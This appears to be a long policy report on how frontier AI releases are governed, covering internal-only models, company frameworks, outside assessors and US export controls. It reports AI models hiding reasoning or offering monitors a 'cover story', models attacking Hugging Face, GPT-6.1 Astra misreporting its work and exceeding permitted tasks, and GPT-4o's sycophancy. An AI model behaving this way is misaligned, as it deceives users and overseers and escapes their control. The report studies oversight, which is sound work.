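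Applied to a frontier model, the method leaves out third parties, such as a person whose bank account a stranger empties with the model's help. It includes only producers and buyers, so a fault matters through its costs to the producer and its effect on sales. A developer could add harm to third parties to its own losses in step 4, but it would have to choose how much weight to give that harm, because the method cannot determine this.

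For step 2, Arce and colleagues suggest that a developer that knows little about a rival's costs and preferences start from its own and add some uncertainty. A developer in a hurry will then tend to predict that its rivals are too, and its simulations will give it a reason to launch early. Evidence of what rivals have done, such as Anthropic's nine-week wait, is a better starting point.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

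On 24 November 2026, Mills reported a debate about keeping new frontier models internal or not training them at all. The debate starts from the claim that the newest models are hard, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or produce a "cover story" for the people who monitor them. Insiders disagree about whether researchers can fix this.

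Internal use has advantages if the main danger is misuse. Criminals cannot send requests to a model that only employees can use, and competitors cannot distil it. A company can watch several thousand employees much more closely than hundreds of millions of users. The company can also release the model later if safeguards improve.

A company can still give the public some of a model's benefits by sharing what it produces without sharing the model. According to Mills, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Other mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model. The repairs that OpenAI sent to Linux's maintainers are another example of sharing only a model's output. A company could also stop short of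 a normal release by offering narrow products for business, science or mathematics without the model's full abilities. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes this approach as under consideration.

But the claim that the models are hard to control is a poor argument for internal use in particular. A model that deceives its monitors can also do so while working for the company's own engineers, who often use it with fewer safeguards. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. According to IBTimes UK, Neera Tanden, a former adviser in the Biden White House, responded to the report by arguing that companies shouldn't release technology they can't control. If they can't control it, there is also reason to question whether they should be allowed to keep using it internally.

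Internal-only use also has drawbacks that a release doesn't. The company gains abilities that nobody else has, and defenders are at a disadvantage if attackers get similar tools from another source. If the model also helps to build its successor, the gap between the company's models and the public's keeps growing.

A company can rely on a model without ever having to decide whether to release it, and this already happens on a small scale. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, generating data and tasks the model carries out by itself. The company had no plans to release it and told Axios that it was one of many exploratory versions it trains (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Model 2 was only a moderate improvement on Mythos 5, so the example doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding a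 much more capable model.

The two companies answered Mills differently. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, which doesn't address what it will do with models before releasing them. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded the critics' main point: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to do more security work, and might slow down or hold back again even to its own disadvantage.

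That is the better answer, but "may" doesn't commit Anthropic to anything specific. In August the company had said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders would learn more if Anthropic stated which test result would make it stop using a model internally.

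Developers could treat internal use as the first stage of a release, with its own safety case. A new model might start with 20 researchers on an isolated network, then help engineers who review every change it makes, and only later work without supervision. If the model fails at one stage, neither the wider company nor the public gets it. Staging access this way wouldn't satisfy those who think that training such models is already too dangerous.

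### Who gets early access

If a head start is valuable, someone has to decide who gets it. In the first two months after the launch of Mythos Preview, organisations privately lobbied Anthropic for access. The company was working on a formal programme to decide who would get Mythos 5 and later models, but gave no date for the programme in June. Axios called the two developers "kingmakers", because security firms now compete partly on which models they can use. A firm with Mythos 5 may find flaws that an equally skilled firm without it would miss, and then win that firm's customers.

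Lobbying favours organisations that already know the developer or can pay someone to make their case. Some of them are also large customers, which the developer may find hard to refuse. This can happen without bad faith, since a developer in a hurry will naturally start with companies where it already has contacts.

The case for choosing users carefully instead of admitting everyone is that the benefit depends heavily on who gets access. Suppose one restricted-access place is left and there are three applicants. The first is a volunteer group that maintains free software used by 10,000 hospitals, and its repairs would protect the most people. The second is a small clinic with weak defences and no security staff. It has the greatest need but couldn't do much with the model by itself. The third is a security company that could start immediately and would use the model to serve 50 paying clients,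 though they can probably afford other protection.

A developer that cares most about total protection would choose the volunteers. One that prioritizes the worst off would try to help the clinic, perhaps by giving access to a public agency that checks many clinics' software. Only a developer that puts revenue or speed first would choose the security company, though it may still be a reasonable second choice. The developer can at least say which ranking it used.

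A developer can also make the process fairer without settling which aim matters most. Besides publishing its criteria, it could give reasons when it refuses an applicant, let someone outside the sales department hear appeals, and disclose whether a recipient is also an investor or a major customer. If several applicants have equally good claims, it could draw lots. Places could expire after a few months, so that early partners have to show what they repaired and others get a turn. Kembery and Reed's proposal would also help, since an organisation that knows the conditions in advance can prepare to meet them and doesn't have to build its defences around access that may vanish without warning.

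Giving more organisations access is fairer but less secure, because each one adds employees who might misuse the model and accounts that thieves could steal. A public list of recipients lets critics check for favouritism, but it also helps thieves find targets. A developer could publish the criteria and the number of recipients of each kind, and show the full list only to an independent reviewer. Excluded organisations would then have to trust the reviewer, which is easier if they had some say in choosing who it is.

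## How companies make and check the decision

Before a company releases a model, usually its safety staff collect the evidence and its executives decide whether to approve the launch. Their procedures determine whether a bad test result stops the launch or just goes into a report.

### From training to withdrawal

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Researchers first train and test the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments with no live internet access. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally outsiders get it.

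During training, when OpenAI's staff know least about how a model will behave, they rely heavily on isolation and monitoring. They test the isolation by having teams of the company's strongest models try to break out. As a model gains wider access, its behaviour and the controls around it matter more.

Outside specialists supply some of the evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates this practice to the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams tested the model's ability to hack and to plan laboratory work, and its tendency to deceive.

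OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The group's leadership rotates in one-year terms to combine experience with fresh views, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership, which is also responsible for revenue, has the final say on whether to accept the group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

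OpenAI's November 2026 account is looser. It says decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group but does not explain which decisions can skip this review.

OpenAI said in 2024 that the board committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed. But a board can find its formal powers hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, reportedly because it believed he had misled directors. About 95 per cent of staff signed a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts, and he was soon reinstated. A director who wants to block a launch has reason to fear a similar backlash, although the 2023 dispute was not about a particular launch.

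OpenAI publishes a system card when it launches a model. It has committed to reassessing its safeguards if new evidence emerges, and it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

Anyone checking whether an OpenAI launch followed the rules has to consult two documents. The Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, and the Frontier Governance Framework covers its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

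### Who decides at four companies

The table compares OpenAI's procedure with those of three competitors. It draws partly on *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), and the first column gives each framework's date because companies revise them often.

| Company and framework | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, under revision since August 2026 | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Leadership; the board committee can delay a release | Framework, system cards |
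| Anthropic, 2025 policy, rewritten in February 2026 | Safety staff | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The same two; high-risk cases also go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Policy, system cards and, since the rewrite, risk reports |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff who prepare a response plan after a model reaches an alert threshold | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | The councils, by refusing to approve the plan | Framework, model cards |
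| Meta, 2025 | Research and product teams, with specialist reviewers | A leadership team | The same team | Framework, model cards for its Llama models |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic also comes closest to giving a safety officer a part in the decision. Google DeepMind names three councils as examples of bodies that might approve a response plan, so an outsider cannot tell which of them would make the final decision on a given model.

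### How the published frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. The researchers derived 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on all of them. For each score, they recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements.

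Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also calculates a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve:

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
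| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, probably because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries. Any company can designate someone who can stop a launch, but nobody yet knows how to estimate the chance of an AI disaster well.

For significant steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider", and readers could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having a dedicated executive risk officer and three companies scored 25 per cent, but the others had described no such role, and the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody had listed in advance, so reviewers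 might follow every written step and never consider a new kind of harm.

The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company could keep a strict procedure private, or publish a good one and ignore it. The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Another team might have scored some passages differently.

Vague wording also gives companies a legal advantage. California can fine a large developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A court could more easily enforce a promise to stop at a stated test result than a statement that the company "may consider" stopping.

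### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The evaluation found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. Anthropic made a larger change two months later and explained why. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had required it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies instead on a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

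Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would help nobody if the company stopped training while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It had also found that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made an automatic pause hard to apply.

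Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told the magazine that the change was understandable. But he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. A separate problem is that if every developer adopted the same condition, only the leader could be obliged to pause, and only when its lead was large. No developer would have to pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

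Anthropic delayed training and paused the general release of its most advanced models that November, showing that it could still pause without a pledge. A pledge would have let rivals and the public know beforehand what would trigger and end a pause, and it matters most when a company would prefer to continue.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

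The model did well on automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it before the launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, so the testers had no test results to support their concern. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

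By Sunday 27 April, the problem was obvious. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The user trial was very unlikely to catch this fault, because a model that has learned to please people tends to do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that limited flattery. It then relied partly on users' approval to decide whether to launch the model.

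OpenAI afterwards decided that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and let some users volunteer for earlier trials.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the launch. In internal tests, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes failing to report accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without asking first, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't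 quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users about its work.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less prone than its predecessor to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. This improvement may be related to the failures, since a model that persists at all costs may also be more willing to ignore a limit. Jain acknowledged that safety involves trade-offs, but OpenAI didn't let the improvement make up for the failures.

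A few weeks before this decision, GPT-6 Astra went on sale despite its "Critical" rating for hacking, with the stronger safeguards that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* called for. Astra's dangerous ability therefore led to more protection, whereas a tendency to disobey and mislead users stopped the later launch. This distinction is reasonable if safeguards can keep criminals from using an ability but cannot make an assistant honest with the customer it works for.

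A company also loses less by shelving an update than by shelving a flagship. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI planned to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's underlying model for further training, so it didn't lose the whole investment, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. On the other hand, the announcement came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, on the day that Anthropic launched a competing model. OpenAI was also under pressure from Florida's attorney general, who was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety checks. Nobody outside the company can tell how much this pressure influenced the decision, because OpenAI hasn't published the standard that the model failed to meet.

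GPT-6.1 Astra was also an easier decision than the GPT-4o update because its test results were bad, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI would now stop a launch if every measurement was favourable but a few experts were uneasy.

### Assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigate. They had six days on site in total and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026). In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge.

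OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the programme also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. If one of these claims fails, OpenAI could still rely on the others, but with less confidence.

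METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It can study versions of the model saved during training and records from the monitoring system, and it can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed. The two also hope to test OpenAI's monitoring more broadly, but they haven't agreed on the scope.

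Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will check whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating for a higher score). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce's report will list what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions.

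Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* compares this to contract work, which is fair. The work may make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an independent check on a release.

Anthropic had announced its own arrangement with METR a month earlier. The table compares it with the two OpenAI assessments whose terms are clearest:

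| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, saved training versions, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected tests |
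| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo must inform OpenAI before serious talks with anyone else | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; statements by staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
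| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| If they disagree about a redaction | METR can say publicly whether it was justified | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions | Transluce can appeal to executives and the board committee, and report any meaningful effect publicly |

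Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

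Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

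The restriction on internal-only models matters most for decisions about release. Suppose Transluce finds in December that OpenAI's tests miss deception in a model due to launch in February. It can tell OpenAI, and the board committee will receive the full report, but the public won't learn of the finding while the model remains internal. Publishing the finding after launch could help customers avoid a bad model, but it couldn't add to the pressure for a delay.

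### The company still chooses

Both companies choose their own assessors, and OpenAI also approves the individuals whom Transluce sends. Suppose five qualified organisations are available, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of objecting to a particular unsafe launch. If one is chosen at random, the chance of an objection is 70 per cent. If the company can predict their views and picks the one most favourable to the launch, the chance falls to about 17 per cent (0.7⁵), because the company will face an objection only if all five would object.

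OpenAI doesn't seem to have chosen this way. METR had already published a detailed report on the company's most embarrassing incident, and even thezvi, who is critical of the terms, thinks all four organisations are good choices. A greater concern is that evaluators depend on the company for future access, which gives them a reason to be tactful even if they take no money. Transluce, for example, hopes to do a longer assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI has agreed to the intention but hasn't committed to the assessment.

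Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) also reports the company's four requirements for a good evaluator: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Anthropic's agreement with METR meets the last two better than OpenAI's agreements do. But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and they work for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR has no such authority behind it.

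No assessor at either company can stop a launch. One argument for this is that a private non-profit isn't accountable to the public either, and might reject a model that hospitals badly need without having to answer to them. The company could keep the decision but answer each serious finding in writing before launch. Someone other than the company could also choose the assessors and decide how long they have access, so that a harsh report wouldn't put the next assessment at risk.

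thezvi notes that none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. Transluce's planned follow-up would come closer, since it would cover how test results affect release decisions.

### When staff object

Employees may know about a problem long before an assessor does. OpenAI has a published policy for raising concerns, and Anthropic's policy has let staff report violations anonymously to the responsible scaling officer. Employees can also write to the board, sign a public petition or resign. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, was one of nearly 1,400 people who signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports her guess that the signatories were 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the leading developers.

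Resignation draws attention to a problem but removes someone who might have helped fix it. Eight people known for their concern about AI safety left OpenAI within a few months in 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a team working on how to control very capable AI, said safety had come second to "shiny products". Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up his equity so he could criticise the company.

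In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said his managers cited how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job, but gave no details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing company secrets.

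OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company did not say publicly what they had shared. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge who is right. A company needs to punish real leaks, since a stolen training method could help a less careful rival.

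The dismissals can discourage other staff from speaking up, whatever the true reason for them. In their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the three researchers warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They also asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

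Six weeks later, the rules for Apollo's assessment added to the difficulty. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, the evaluator must inform OpenAI before they can have a serious conversation. Someone who has just seen colleagues dismissed after working with outside evaluators may decide not to make contact. Confidential interviews would remove much of that fear. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Apollo would still have to verify what employees said before publishing it, but it would know what to investigate.

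## How governments review and restrict releases

If a company and its own reviewers agree to release a model, only a government can overrule them. The US government first did this in June 2026, ten days after President Donald Trump signed an order that relied on voluntary cooperation.

### Early access under the June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had refused to sign an earlier draft on 21 May, hours before the planned ceremony, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, describes the signed order as a scaled-back version of that draft.

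The administration justified the order mainly on cybersecurity grounds. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security considerations but rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Officials were to design classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

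A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Under the order, public release comes after this partner stage. Journalists often leave the stage out and describe the access as 30 days before public release. The order doesn't set a length for the partner stage. A developer that used the full 30 days and then gave its partners six weeks would have to start about ten weeks before the public launch.

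The order also shows how officials hoped to use the time. They were to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

Developers could decline to take part. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that the order says its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, despite officials' earlier talk of an "FDA for AI". That assurance covers only one section, however, and another leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports. The order also gives nobody a right to sue the government for breaking it.

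### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it disabled both models for everyone.

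The government had learned that Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein sets out the two sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that the method enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws.

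Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported tests of the same requests on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do this too. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests, because the other models were available. If the result holds, the method gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. The tests don't rule out that a more skilled attacker could have got more out of Fable 5.

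Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order in Congress in July. When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had evaluated the risk itself, and he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that does such work. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The researchers may have reached that view only after the order. Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the department acted on its testers' advice or against it.

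The government's political dispute with Anthropic made the export order harder to trust. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. None of this shows that the security concern was false, but a published standard would have let people judge the order without guessing at the government's motives.

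### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds that Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials call this notice an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Kessler said that the letter didn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

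Export law plainly covers sending controlled technology abroad. It also covers giving that technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which counts as an export to the person's home country. This rule fits model weights fairly well, but Fable 5's users only exchange requests and answers with Anthropic's servers, without receiving the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this exchange "releases" any technology. The department's rules say that potential access alone doesn't count. They also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the rule on foreigners inside the country, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation. The object code exclusion weakens that answer, because it shows that access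 isn't necessarily a release just because laborious extraction is possible.

Mayer Brown adds that the department published three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 in which it treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law didn't cover it. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national.

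Rozenshtein considers the government's position more plausible. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and software for cyberattacks can be a controlled item. A model's answer might therefore be controlled technology even if access to the model isn't. This theory would support a ban on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Fable 5's filters couldn't block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

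Anthropic complied and negotiated. Its customers had no part in the talks, and one of them, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court on 23 June to set the order aside. Legion, which has employees in Canada, argued that the order exceeded the government's legal powers. A week later the government lifted the controls, which removed the order Legion was challenging. Emergency restrictions can easily end before a judge rules on them, so the legal question may return with the next model.

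### Partial reversal and conditions

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The permission also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. In a letter seen by Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had produced "significant progress". More than 100 companies and institutions stood to regain access to Mythos 5, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026).

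The government had let the less restricted product return first. This makes sense if officials trusted vetted users more than filters. It fits less well with an order directed at foreigners, since an American criminal could have used Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, rapid notice of serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and computing power for official tests. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman's Reuters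 report on the letter.

The settlement bound one company and set no standard for others. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) objects that nobody outside the talks knows what triggered the order or what satisfied the government. It also warns that developers may disclose fewer weaknesses if doing so risks a recall. Anthropic had worked with officials on Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the launch and still lost the model, so a competitor could reasonably question the benefit of cooperating.

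### Approving GPT-5.6 customer by customer

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to start with a small group. Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, adds that Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to proceed until more agencies had agreed.

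No law required OpenAI to accept the request. It probably followed from the June order, but the framework for carrying out that order wasn't due until August. An unnamed source quoted in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* said that OpenAI had shown officials the model's abilities and that both sides considered it on a par with Mythos. The government didn't publish its own assessment.

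OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June and objected to the arrangement the same day. It said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. According to TechCentral, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". The public launch followed in July.

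OpenAI was right to separate testing from the choice of customers, though it had a commercial reason to object and chooses early customers itself when it is free to. Government testers may know things about attackers that a company doesn't, while a list of approved customers gives officials power over businesses that have done nothing wrong. A business left off the list had nowhere to appeal, because OpenAI could say that the government had decided, and the government had published no criteria to challenge.

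The government's invitation to OpenAI was voluntary only in a formal sense, because a threat backed it. OpenAI could legally have refused, but Anthropic's experience gave it good reason not to. When Representative Ami Bera asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the June order.

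### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its review framework by the deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed this two days later but wouldn't describe the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The tests and thresholds are classified, and the White House didn't publish the framework itself, although it is unclassified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

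In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to release its secret framework for reviewing AI models. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, they argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, because officials had shown the framework to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source ones. Large developers that know the procedure can plan their launches and contracts around it, while small ones can't tell whether their next model will need a review, how long that will take or what the reviewers will want to see.

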